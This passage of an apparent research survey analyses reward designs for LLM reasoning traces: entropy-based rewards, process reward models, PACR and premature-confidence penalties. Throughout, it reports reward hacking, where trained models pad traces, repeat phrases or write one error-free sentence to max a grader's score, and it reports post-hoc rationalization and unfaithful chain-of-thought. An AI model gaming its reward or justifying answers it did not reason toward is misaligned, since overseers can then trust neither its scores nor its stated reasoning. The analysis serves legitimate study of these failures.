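Momentum can also reward longer traces. After an early drop of 2 nats, *S* stays positive, so further steps add to the total even when entropy doesn't change. The same early drop earns 8.19 over six steps and 17.3 over 20, and the total approaches 20 as the trace grows. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

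Under the formula in *ETR*, another step adds to the reward whenever γ*S*_T + Δ is above zero. Yet *ETR* argues that once the model is confident, further steps rarely reduce entropy and are "therefore disfavored". After the early drop in the six-step example, *S*₆ is 1.31, so a seventh step at unchanged entropy adds 1.18, and one that raises entropy by 1 nat still adds 0.18.

Yet traces became much shorter in training, probably because their entropy wasn't falling to begin with. Before training, the correlation between step number and entropy was positive or close to zero. When entropy rises, the same multiplier penalizes longer traces more. The penalty for an early rise of 2 nats is 8.19 in a trace of six steps and 17.3 in one of 20. Training then made the correlation negative, which would weaken the pressure to be short and could eventually reverse it. The runs lasted only 207 updates,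 roughly one pass through 7,000 mathematics problems, so they may have ended before any padding appeared.

### Results and ablations

The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.0%, while average length fell from 8,474 tokens to 2,746. Accuracy also rose and length fell for four other models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a coding benchmark, which the training data didn't cover, the 7B model's accuracy stayed at 75% while it used about a quarter as many tokens.

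The ablations on this model show which parts of the reward mattered:

| Training reward | Average accuracy | Length on MATH-500 | Length on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.1% | 4,200 | 11,300 |
| Correctness and equal weights | 63.4% | 3,600 | 10,000 |
| Correctness and momentum (ETR) | 68.0% | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Momentum only | 49.2% | 700 | 700 |

No experiment compared the method with GRPO on outcome rewards alone. The equal-weights version is the nearest substitute because its bonus does not depend on the path. It achieved about half the gain in accuracy but little of the reduction in trace length. Without the correctness reward, the model wrote very short traces and became less accurate than before training.

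The accuracy figures are noisy. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, and the model answered each problem once. On the 30 AIME problems, it solved 12 with γ = 0.5, 8 with 0.8 and 17 with 0.9. *ETR* takes this as evidence that performance is highly sensitive to γ, but such an uneven pattern could easily be due to chance.

Some of the improvement may come from finishing within the token limit. All responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, and the original model used all of them on a chemistry question that the trained model reasoned through in 940. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this for a similar reward in *InfoDensity*. Their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 27.6% of the 381 problems that the original had failed, and in almost all of those cases the original had run out of tokens before giving an answer.

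None of these results show when the model decides. *ETR* reports accuracy, length, entropy trends and counts of words such as "wait", but doesn't report early answering or any test of faithfulness. The reasoning got shorter mostly because wordier steps became terse, and less because the model dropped steps or reflection. In the 667-token trace, the model works out the side of an octagon and then checks the result several times. That could be real calculation or an account of an answer the model already had. Running early answering on the ETR model and its equal-weights counterpart would show whether momentum changed when the model commits to an answer.

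### Does a fall in entropy mean a decision?

Two features of ETR limit the worry about early commitment. The first is that only correct traces receive the bonus:

*R* = 1 + λ*R*(entropy) if the answer is correct, and −1 if it is wrong

As with the bonus from Jiang's group, deciding first earns more reward only on questions that the model can get right without its trace, and ETR's training problems came from the harder levels of their collection. The condition still allows a reward for a lucky guess followed by a justification. It also isn't quite the "hard constraint" that *ETR* calls it, because the entropy term has no lower limit. With λ = 0.1, an early rise of 2 nats in a long trace would take 2 points off the reward for a correct answer, making it equal to the reward for a wrong one.

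The second feature is that the entropy is measured over the next token, not the answer. During a long multiplication, a model may be nearly certain of each digit it writes before it can state the product, and once it is sure of the product, it may still be unsure whether to write "so" or "therefore". Training a model to lower next-token entropy therefore doesn't directly push it to commit to an answer earlier. It may do so indirectly, since text written towards a fixed answer is probably more predictable, but the ETR experiments didn't test this.

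*ETR* also describes its measure inconsistently. Its formula uses the entropy at a single point after each step, while an appendix describes an average over the step. The choice could matter. When the program treated every token as a step, average length fell to 1,536 tokens and accuracy fell to 56.3%, below the original model's.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real choices between lines of reasoning or just uncertainty. Wei and colleagues tested whether the entropy drop at a single step could separate correct steps from a trace's first error. Across five models, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, no better than chance. Whole traces were more informative, with correct ones ending at lower entropy. However, the traces were written by models other than the five tested.

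That relationship may not hold after training. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), entropy at the most consequential tokens fell further in wrong traces than in correct ones, so the model ended up more confident in its mistakes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that, for tokens overall, failed traces kept higher entropy than correct ones under six training objectives. The results may differ because the papers measured entropy over different sets of tokens.

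Measuring uncertainty about the answer would make the reward track the commitment point more closely, but a large drop still wouldn't indicate a correct answer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* measured this uncertainty by sampling five answers after each step, and found almost no correlation between the total drop and correctness (−0.06). The number of steps at which uncertainty rose correlated more strongly with correctness (−0.38 on MATH-500).

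### Other rewards on the shape of uncertainty

Several later or concurrent rewards also use next-token entropy but favour different paths. The reward from Jiang's group adds up the drops, ignores the rises and divides by the logarithm of the trace's length. InfoDensity replaces each entropy with the highest value from that point to the end, then averages:

quality = 1 − average of max(*H*ₜ, …, *H*_T) / log 20

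A late spike therefore raises every earlier value too. InfoDensity multiplies this score by a mild length penalty and, like the reward from Jiang's group, applies only to correct traces. Here are the scores for the five invented paths, leaving out the length penalty and a small noise threshold in the other reward:

| Path | Jiang's group | InfoDensity quality |
|---|---|---|
| Drop at the start | 1.03 | 0.55 |
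| Drop, then a spike | 1.54 | 0.44 |
| Steady fall | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| Drop at the end | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 0.67 |

InfoDensity gives its highest score to a path with low entropy from the start, while ETR doesn't reward such a path. Of these designs, InfoDensity comes closest to rewarding a model for being sure before it reasons. On the distilled 7B model, it was more accurate than ETR (72.2% against 68.0%) but used about 60% more tokens. On Qwen3-8B, it was slightly less accurate but used fewer tokens. Wei and colleagues didn't report early answering either.

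The reward from Jiang's group has the same flaw as the cyclist's. It gives a bonus for falls in entropy and no penalty for rises, so a model can gain reward by raising entropy and then lowering it again. Jiang and colleagues checked for this and found that the ratio of total rises to total drops stayed near 1. But any long trace would have a ratio near 1, because drops minus rises must equal the starting entropy minus the final entropy. That difference is at most a few nats, while the drops alone came to about 281 nats per trace after the first phase of training.

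In their other check, they counted how often entropy changed direction. The count fell from 1,013 per trace under plain GRPO to 683 after the first phase, but the traces had also become shorter. The rate per token barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.42. So the swings didn't become more frequent, though they could have become larger.

Unlike ETR, this study included a comparison with outcome-only training. On a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO reached an average accuracy of 64.2%, and the first phase of the new training reached 66.8% with traces about 8% shorter. The full method adds a second phase that rewards brevity. The best of its four runs reached 68.4%, but the average across runs was 66.1%.

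*ProSR* (2026), which trains models on spatial questions about images, sets a much looser requirement. It divides the reasoning into thirds and penalizes the model only if average entropy rises from the middle third to the last by more than a set margin. None of the five invented paths would incur the penalty. Because a model can stay uncertain for most of its trace under this rule, it has little incentive to settle early.

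## Rewarding progress toward the correct answer

The rewards described so far track how settled or certain a model is, and they use the correct answer only at the end of a trace, if at all. Other rewards score each step by whether it brings the model closer to the correct answer. Most of them use a second model, called a process reward model, to grade the steps. One recent design, PACR, instead uses the belief of the model being trained.

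### Step labels from people and from sampling

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which a process reward model estimates the probability *q* that the latest step is correct, and the reward is log *q*. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues had human raters label the steps for training. This worked well for mathematics, but the cost makes it hard to scale.

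The Math-Shepherd method, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, gets its labels by sampling:

1. Cut a trace after a given step.
2. Have a model write several continuations from that point.
3. Score the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer.
4. Train the process reward model to predict these scores.

If 6 of 8 continuations from a step succeed, the step scores 0.75. Bachmann and colleagues call this success rate potential. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that the rate mixes the quality of the latest step with how promising the earlier steps were. If a trace has reached the right answer by step 20, nearly every continuation will succeed, so step 21 scores about 0.99 whether it checks the answer or just repeats it.

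If training adds up the step scores, ten idle steps at the end add 9.9 to the reward. Summing also gives a higher reward for settling early. If the beliefs in the example traces were success rates, the five steps would total 4.77 for EARLY, 3.19 for GRADUAL and 2.79 for WAVERING.

Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained a model by scoring each step on how often a strong model succeeded when continuing from it. A strong model can often succeed even after a step that achieves nothing, so the model being trained learned to only rephrase the question.

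### Scoring the change

Their alternative, the process advantage verifier, predicts how much a step changes the success rate:

progress = success rate after the step − success rate before it

An idle step now gets no reward. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, as they do for drops in entropy, so EARLY's total is 0.09 and the other two traces get 0.89 each.

The success rates have to come from a different model, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. Standard reinforcement learning already compares each step with what the model would achieve on average from that point, so measuring progress on the model itself would add nothing. A prover that is too strong or too weak doesn't help, because its success rate hardly changes from step to step.

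One way to build a prover is to give the original model *K* attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability *Q*, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*)^*K*. Suppose a good step raises *Q* from 0.1 to 0.3. With *K* = 4, the prover's success rate rises from 0.34 to 0.76, which makes the step's benefit easier to see. With *K* = 32, it rises only from 0.97 to almost 1, so the step looks nearly worthless.

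In Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding progress as well as the outcome raised accuracy on mathematics problems by about 7 percentage points over rewarding the outcome alone. Training also needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Part of the advantage comes from rewarding useful steps in traces that end in a wrong answer.

A progress reward counts a correct guess as progress, although it doesn't favour early commitment as such. If the model writes the right answer in its first sentence, the prover's success rate jumps to nearly 1 and that sentence receives almost all the reward. The steps that follow receive almost none, whether they are a real derivation or a justification made up afterwards. Guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is likely to be right, because a wrong answer in the first sentence will usually lower the prover's success rate.

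*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the idea to long traces. Its method, MRT, divides the reasoning into episodes and rewards progress in each one. The stated aim is to minimize cumulative regret, roughly the total shortfall from the best possible performance during the reasoning. MRT improved the models' final accuracy and their use of extra reasoning time.

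If the best possible belief is 1 at each of the six checkpoints, the regret is 0.33 for EARLY, 2.71 for GRADUAL and 3.11 for WAVERING. The aim of minimizing regret therefore favours a model that has the answer from the start, but the reward gives EARLY the smallest progress bonus.

### Charging for mistakes

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change the score in another way. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains the process reward model to predict *h*ₜ, the probability that the trace goes wrong for good at step *t*, given that all the earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is:

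*r*ₜ = log(1 − *h*ₜ)

The product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_T) is the estimated probability that the trace ends correctly, and these rewards add up to its log over the whole trace.

The reward for a step can't be positive, so idle steps never raise the total. Ten steps with *h* = 0.01 lower the total by 0.10, while one probable error with *h* = 0.9 lowers it by 2.30. The estimated probability of success can't rise as the trace goes on, so if the process reward model mistakes a sound step for a fatal error, later steps can't raise the estimate again.

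Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from the theorem on reward shaping. That theorem shows that shaping preserves a goal already defined by another reward, but their main experiment has no other reward. The step rewards just add up to a learned estimate of whether the answer is right. CRM is therefore in effect an outcome reward with better credit assignment across steps, and it gives no extra reward for settling on an answer early.

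The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward and no answer key. The model scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary process reward model and 76.2% for training on an answer key alone. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it scored 43.3%, but 33.3% when they combined the reward with the answer key. That drop is three problems, so it may be due to chance.

### How models exploit the grader

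In the same experiments, the ordinary process reward model gave increasing rewards while accuracy fell. The traces became long and repetitive, as one would expect if steps that make no progress still score well. On an arithmetic sequence problem, one model set up the right equations, then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over until the text broke down into fragments.

CRM avoided this, but not simply because its rewards are never positive. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other rewards. One was the log of the ordinary model's score, which is also never positive. The other replaced CRM's log(1 − *h*) with 1 − *h*, which is never negative. Both produced very short traces and scored 71.4% on MATH-500. The short traces are surprising in the second case, since a positive reward for every step should encourage longer ones.

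In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied how models exploit process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With a grader called Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With a grader from the Qwen team, which looks for the first wrong step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the grader to penalize.

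To see what Skywork was rewarding, the researchers had another model rephrase the traces without changing the mathematics:

| Traces on AIME 2025 | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) to style, because rephrasing removed that much. Rephrasing ordinary traces barely changed the scores of a larger Skywork model, so the drop probably isn't a side effect of the rewriting. But the other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

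The setting made exploitation likely because the model was too small for these problems, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them, and there was no outcome reward to discourage exploitation. But the graders also had weaknesses unrelated to training. When the researchers deleted the question and left only the solution, the Qwen grader's score fell by just 0.07 on average. Researchers usually test graders on finding errors or ranking finished traces, as *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, but neither test shows what happens when a model trains against the scores.

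A model that writes one empty sentence isn't rationalizing, because it isn't defending anything. The Skywork result is closer to the worry about rationalization, because it shows that training can make an argument look better to a grader without making its conclusion more likely to be right.

### PACR and rising belief in the true answer

PACR, or Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward, does without a grader. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, use early answering during training to get the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *Y* after each step. The gain from step *k* is:

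*C*ₖ = log *p*(*Y* after step *k*) − log *p*(*Y* before step *k*)

The sparse version of PACR rewards the share of steps with a positive gain. That share has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward, and the correctness of the final answer has 0.9. The dense version gives each step its own bonus, based on the size of the gains from that step onward. Both versions apply to every trace, including those that end in a wrong answer.

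Bayes' rule gives the gain a second meaning. Write *h* for the latest step, and take the question and the earlier steps as given:

*p*(*Y* | *h*) = *p*(*h* | *Y*) × *p*(*Y*) / *p*(*h*)

Dividing both sides by *p*(*Y*) and taking logs gives:

*C* = log [*p*(*Y* | *h*) / *p*(*Y*)] = log [*p*(*h* | *Y*) / *p*(*h*)]

The gain is therefore the log of how much more likely the step is when the answer is known than when it isn't. If a model would write a step 20% of the time without the answer and 60% of the time with it, the step gets a gain of log 3, or 1.10. PACR thus favours steps that a model is much more likely to write when it knows the answer. These can be key insights, but they can also be sentences that steer towards the answer for no good reason or just state it.

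### A proof that relies on rationalization

Yoon and colleagues use the identity to justify the reward. They imagine an "oracle", the same model with access to the correct answer, and prove that its steps raise confidence in that answer on average. The average gain equals the KL divergence between the model's distributions over steps with and without the answer, which is never negative.

To connect this to good reasoning, they assume that a model with access to the answer can write a faithful and logically sound path to it. They call this assumption well founded because "modern LLMs excel at rationalization". But the proof doesn't depend on the steps being sound. It also holds if *Y* is a wrong answer, in which case steps written towards *Y* raise confidence in it. And even if sound steps raise confidence on average, a step that raises confidence need not be sound.

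However, *p*(*h* | *Y*) can also be interpreted without assuming that the model knows the answer. Suppose a model writes 100 possible next steps without seeing the answer, and 20 of them apply a certain formula. If the model has to answer right after each step, it is correct in 10 of the 100 cases, and 6 of those 10 use the formula. The formula appears in 20% of all cases and 60% of the successful ones, so the ratio is again 3. On this reading, PACR favours steps that are common among the model's own successes, much as an outcome reward does.

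Bayes' rule supports only this second reading. The two readings are equivalent only under the assumption about rationalization, since a model with the answer in its prompt may write quite differently. The rule also requires the model's belief before the step, 0.10 in this example, to equal the average of its beliefs after the step. This condition fails when a model can find the answer only by working it out, because its belief then rises along most paths. The identity is therefore only approximate for real models, and it is least accurate on the questions where reasoning matters most.

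If the identity held, the ideal update that He and colleagues used to analyse majority voting would show where PACR leads. The update multiplies the old probability of a trace by exp(*r*/β). With the total gain as the reward and β = 1, the new probability is *p*(trace) × *p*(trace | *Y*) / *p*(trace), which equals *p*(trace | *Y*). The model would end up writing each trace as often as it occurred among its successful attempts before the update. If some of those successes were lucky guesses with a justification attached, they would make up the same fraction of the new model's traces as they did of the old model's successes.

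### The example traces under PACR

This table shows the scores for the three example traces. The last column is the dense bonus averaged over the five steps, with all three traces in one group and later gains not discounted.

| Trace | Share of rising steps | Sum of rises only | Sum of all changes | Average dense bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| GRADUAL | 1.0 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
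| WAVERING | 0.6 | 4.24 | 2.29 | 0.83 |

The sparse version ignores the size of each rise, so EARLY and GRADUAL score the same. A model able to answer correctly at the outset could earn the full bonus by writing text that raised its belief slightly at every step. The bonus stays small, though, even when every trace in the group is correct, because Yoon and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1 and use a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

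Their introduction says that PACR rewards "any positive change", which suggests that falls don't count. In that case WAVERING would earn the most under the dense version, since its three rises add up to 4.24. But the formula does include falls:

return for step *k* = *C*ₖ + γ*C*ₖ₊₁ + γ²*C*ₖ₊₂ + … to the end of the trace

The program then rescales the returns at each step so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. No step therefore gets a negative bonus, even one that lowers belief.

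With γ = 1, WAVERING still scores higher than GRADUAL, because every fall leaves the model's belief low again and the return from a low point is large. Even WAVERING's drop from 0.70 to 0.30 gets a bonus of 0.81, because of the rise that follows. With γ = 0.9 the two traces tie at 0.72, and with γ = 0.5 GRADUAL scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.60. Yoon and colleagues give no value for γ, so it is unclear whether their dense version discourages wavering at all.

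EARLY's score of zero makes early commitment look less rewarding than it is. All traces on the same question start from the same belief, because the model has written nothing yet, so EARLY and GRADUAL could not both be traces on the same question. A more realistic comparison is a trace that starts at 0.10, jumps to 0.92 in its first step and then continues like EARLY. It gets the full sparse bonus and the same total gain as GRADUAL, 2.29. If γ is below 1, its first step also has a higher return than GRADUAL's first step, because nearly all the gain comes at once. Dense PACR therefore gives a model some incentive to reach the right answer immediately, however it does so. Confident guessing is a poor way to do this on hard questions, because a wrong guess lowers belief in the correct answer.

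### Does belief rise more steadily in sound reasoning?

Yoon and colleagues offer evidence that PACR favours good reasoning and not just any text that ends in the right answer. They took traces that reached the correct answer and had GPT-5 rate the logic of each from 0 to 5. Coherent traces had a larger share of steps that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer than spurious traces, which reached it through flawed or irrelevant steps.

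It doesn't rule out rationalization, because GPT-5 judged only the logical faithfulness of the traces, not their causal faithfulness.

Two other findings are weaker. Correct traces had more rising steps than wrong ones, but this is partly automatic, since a trace that ends in the correct answer must usually end with high belief in it. When GPT-5 judged which of two steps was more important, it tended to pick the one with the larger gain. But it was told to choose the step that did more to raise the likelihood of the predicted answer, which is close to the definition of gain.

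The training experiments included a proper comparison with outcome rewards alone. This table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, first on all five mathematics benchmarks and then without the small AIME 2024 set.

| Model and benchmarks | Outcome reward only | Sparse PACR | Dense PACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all five | 41.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Without AIME | 48.8% | 48.3% | 49.4% |
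| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all five | 49.6% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Without AIME | 54.6% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, all five | 54.6% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Without AIME | 58.2% | 60.9% | 60.3% |

PACR helped, but for the two Qwen2.5 models nearly all the improvement came from AIME. In another test, the researchers gave steps with below-average gains a negative bonus. Accuracy then rose faster at first but levelled off sooner, which they attribute to reduced exploration.

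Yoon and colleagues compare accuracy and learning speed, but not when the models commit to an answer or how much they rely on the trace. They already run early answering on every step during training, so the belief trajectories of the PACR and outcome-only models would be easy to compare. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether PACR made models settle on an answer earlier.

### When certainty is about the wrong answer

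PACR uses the correct answer at every step, and a similar reward without it shows why this is an important safeguard. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. A sycophantic model takes its answer from the user, so its trace is likely to be a justification of that answer. Their method rewards each step by how much the model's entropy over possible answers falls, regardless of which answer is correct. A separate outcome reward depends on the final answer.

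Beigi and colleagues describe the step reward as measuring certainty about the correct answer, but entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose there are two possible answers and a step lowers belief in the correct one from 0.5 to 0.1. Entropy falls by 0.37 nats, so the step earns a reward, whereas PACR would penalize it by 1.61. Before normalization, all three example traces earn the same total entropy reward, 0.27, because a belief of 0.10 in the correct answer has the same entropy as one of 0.90.

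The outcome reward has to correct for this, and it seems to have. The researchers report that truthfulness improved by 31.9% to 46.4% across several models and two kinds of sycophancy. A model that adopts fewer of its users' errors has fewer to rationalize, but these figures measure the models' answers, not how the reasoning traces produced them.

### Writing towards a known answer

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained a model to rationalize. They used puzzles such as counting the business days between two dates, which another small model solved at most 18% of the time without a reasoning trace and more than 90% of the time with one. Each of its training prompts stated the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. A comparison model trained on the same traces without seeing the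 answers first. Because the traces were identical, nobody could have told by reading them which model was deriving the answer and which was justifying one it had been given.

The researchers told them apart with a measure they call necessity:

necessity = (log *p*(with trace) − log *p*(without trace)) / −(log *p*(with trace) + log *p*(without trace))

Here *p* is the probability of the model's answer. A score near 1 means the answer depends heavily on the trace, and a score near 0 means the trace makes little difference. As training went on, necessity fell further in the rationalizing model than in the comparison model on all three puzzle types. However, the formula exaggerates small differences between high probabilities. For example, EARLY would score 0.83 and GRADUAL 0.99, even though EARLY's trace raises belief by only 0.09.

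The answer was also in the prompt during testing, so the trace was bound to be unnecessary. The experiment shows that the measure can detect rationalization, but not that a reward would cause it or that the trained model would keep rationalizing once it had to find answers itself.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, come closer to testing what carries over. They study a common way of making training data, in which a model receives a question and its answer and writes a trace to connect them, as PACR's imaginary oracle would. A student model learns from these traces, then answers new questions without being given the answers.

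They measured how strongly the answer shaped the traces in three ways. Lower scores mean less influence.

| How the model wrote the trace | Answer's words in the trace | Influence on each token | Answer recoverable from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Outlined the reasoning first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

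The middle measure is how much next-token entropy falls when the model can see the answer. Telling the model to hide the answer made the wording slightly less revealing but increased the answer's influence on each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear because they were told not to. Outlining the reasoning as abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", reduced all three scores.

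The last measure is another form of PACR's total gain. It is the fraction by which the trace reduces the model's initial surprise at the answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. So PACR rewards something that Peng and colleagues treat as a symptom of rationalization. This conflict is limited because their answers are long chat responses, and a trace that predicts the wording of such a response has probably copied from it. A sound derivation of a short mathematical answer, by contrast, should remove nearly all the surprise. GRADUAL would score 0.996 before any rescaling.

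After training on ordinary reverse traces, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one cause was the training questions, which came from a public chat site and included little competition-level mathematics. Accuracy also fell, to 44.2%, for a student trained on a refined version of the outlined traces.

A better-controlled test used 16,000 questions and compared reverse traces with forward traces, which the same teacher wrote without seeing the answer. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, models trained on reverse traces scored 44.0, compared with 45.2 for models trained on forward traces. With a different teacher, the scores were 35.4 and 37.8. Models trained on the outlined traces did better than both groups, scoring 48.2 with the first teacher and 39.6 with the second, even though the model that wrote those traces had also seen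 the answers. Knowing the answer in advance therefore doesn't stop a model from writing traces that other models can learn from, which modestly supports PACR's assumption.

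## Penalizing early confidence: the most direct test

PACR gives a model credit for any rise in its belief in the correct answer, including a jump in the first sentence. Gai and colleagues want the rise to come later, so their training method, progressive confidence shaping, rewards belief that grows during the trace. They call it premature confidence when a model commits to an answer early and spends the rest of its trace justifying it. They also trained some models with the reward reversed, so their study comes closest to testing whether rewarding early confidence is harmful.

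### Flat confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues began with traces from existing models. They cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and forced the model to answer at each one. Confidence at each point was the share of forced answers that matched the model's own final answer. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between position in the trace and confidence. ρ is 1 if confidence rises at every point and near 0 if there is no trend. By default, they classed a trace as prematurely confident if ρ was below 0.4 and as progressively confident otherwise.

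OpenAI's o3-mini checked the reasoning by splitting each trace into single claims and comparing each claim with the question and the earlier claims. This table counts only critical flaws, those that directly affect the answer. On CommonsenseQA, prematurely confident traces averaged 0.47 flaws and the others averaged 0.17. On GPQA the figures were much closer, at 2.78 and 2.50. The LSAT questions are logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and MuSR questions require combining evidence from long stories, such as murder mysteries.

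| Benchmark | Prematurely confident | Progressively confident |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| GPQA | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| LSAT | 4.75 | 3.71 |
| MuSR | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The link between premature confidence and flawed reasoning is strong only on CommonsenseQA. On MuSR, which group had more flaws depended on the threshold for ρ. The pattern held when Gai and colleagues looked only at correct answers, where flaws can't be a by-product of getting the question wrong. On CommonsenseQA, 10.0% of the prematurely confident correct traces had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the other correct traces. On GPQA, the shares were 71.4% and 56.8%.

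One trace shows the pattern. The model wrote that a character called James would probably favour option D, then answered A. At least 92% of its forced answers had been A at every checkpoint, including the one before the first word. The reasoning clearly didn't produce this answer, but it is also a poor rationalization, since a good one would have argued for A. An audit like this catches a model only when it fails to justify its answer.

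Spearman's ρ is also a strange measure of early commitment, because it ignores how high confidence is. EARLY rises at every checkpoint, from 0.90 to 0.99, so its ρ is 1 and it counts as progressive. A trace with beliefs of 0.55, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90 has a ρ of 0.09 and counts as premature, although the model settles on its final answer only at the last checkpoint. Gai and colleagues repeated the analysis with the score they later used in training. After they chose the best cutoff for each benchmark, this score classified at least 79% of traces the same way as ρ, and the pattern was similar.

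This quirk may partly reconcile Gai and colleagues' finding with CoVo's premise that correct traces settle early. A trace that keeps switching answers tends to have a low ρ as well as a late commitment point, so some of the flawed traces they call premature could count as volatile under CoVo.

### Larger models are confident earlier

Gai and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions, before doing any reinforcement learning themselves. Larger models had a higher share of traces that counted as prematurely confident, even among correct answers. The researchers conclude that larger models are inherently more prone to premature confidence.

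Larger models also know more, which would give the same result. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compared how often models of many sizes gave the same answer with and without a trace, and noted that a model may be able to predict the answer confidently without one. Bentham and Stringham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of models. They corrected for a bias in weak models, which often pick the same letter whatever they write and so appear to ignore their reasoning. The corrected measure tracked accuracy closely (*R*² = 0.74), so it may largely measure whether a model can answer the questions.

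Larger models don't always reach the answer at a different stage, either. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was available at about the same stage in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The full-size model differed, but it was also the only one DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) let models continue freely from partial traces and recorded when most continuations became correct. In Qwen3's long-reasoning mode, this happened 27% of the way through the trace for the 8-billion-parameter model and 25% for the 32-billion one, a difference that could be chance. With that mode off, the figures were 48% and 39%.

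On problems that need written steps, larger models depend on those steps more. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing out every arrangement. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 model carried the error through to its answer 18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model almost always did. Part of that gap arises because small models lose track even without the edit. But on problems where its steps had been right up to the edit, the smallest model still followed the wrong arrangement only 44% of the time.

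Without writing out their reasoning, no capable model did better than chance on four or more swaps. On two swaps, accuracy rose with model size from 9% to 58%. So as models grow, they can answer more of the short problems immediately, and an early-confidence score will penalize that. The results on the long problems show no sign that larger models ignore what they write.

### When outcome training removed the reasoning

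Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with an outcome reward to see how premature confidence develops. In each Countdown puzzle, the model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For example, if the numbers are 467, 55 and 524 and the target is 936, one solution is (467 + 524) − 55.

At some points in training, the model had stopped reasoning. It wrote one equation and closed its trace. In a printed example with a target of 406, the equation actually comes to 504. Gai and colleagues call this vanishing reasoning. They asked one such model to verbalize its thinking, and compared it on 100 puzzles with a model that still wrote full traces:

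| | Reasoning had vanished, then asked to explain | Still wrote full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 98% |
| Flaws found | 169 | 2 |
| Average ρ | 0.11 | 0.62 |

They infer that the requested text had little to do with how the model chose its answer. That is plausible, but the request was also unfamiliar to a model that had learned to write almost nothing. They don't report the model's accuracy without the request, which would show whether the text helped, hurt or made no difference. The model has learned to answer without writing out its reasoning, and any explanation it gives on request may be made up, like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

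They also examined a model that kept writing long traces. Of the 83 traces with ρ below 0.5, 31 (37.3%) had a flaw, compared with 2 of the other 17 (11.8%). Part of this difference follows from how confidence and flaws are defined. For Countdown, confidence means belief in the correct answer, which usually stays low in a wrong trace and so shows little upward trend. The audit also counts every wrong final equation as a flaw. Among correct traces, the rates were 13.3% and 6.2%, and the 6.2% appears to be one trace out of 16.

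### A reward for belief that rises later

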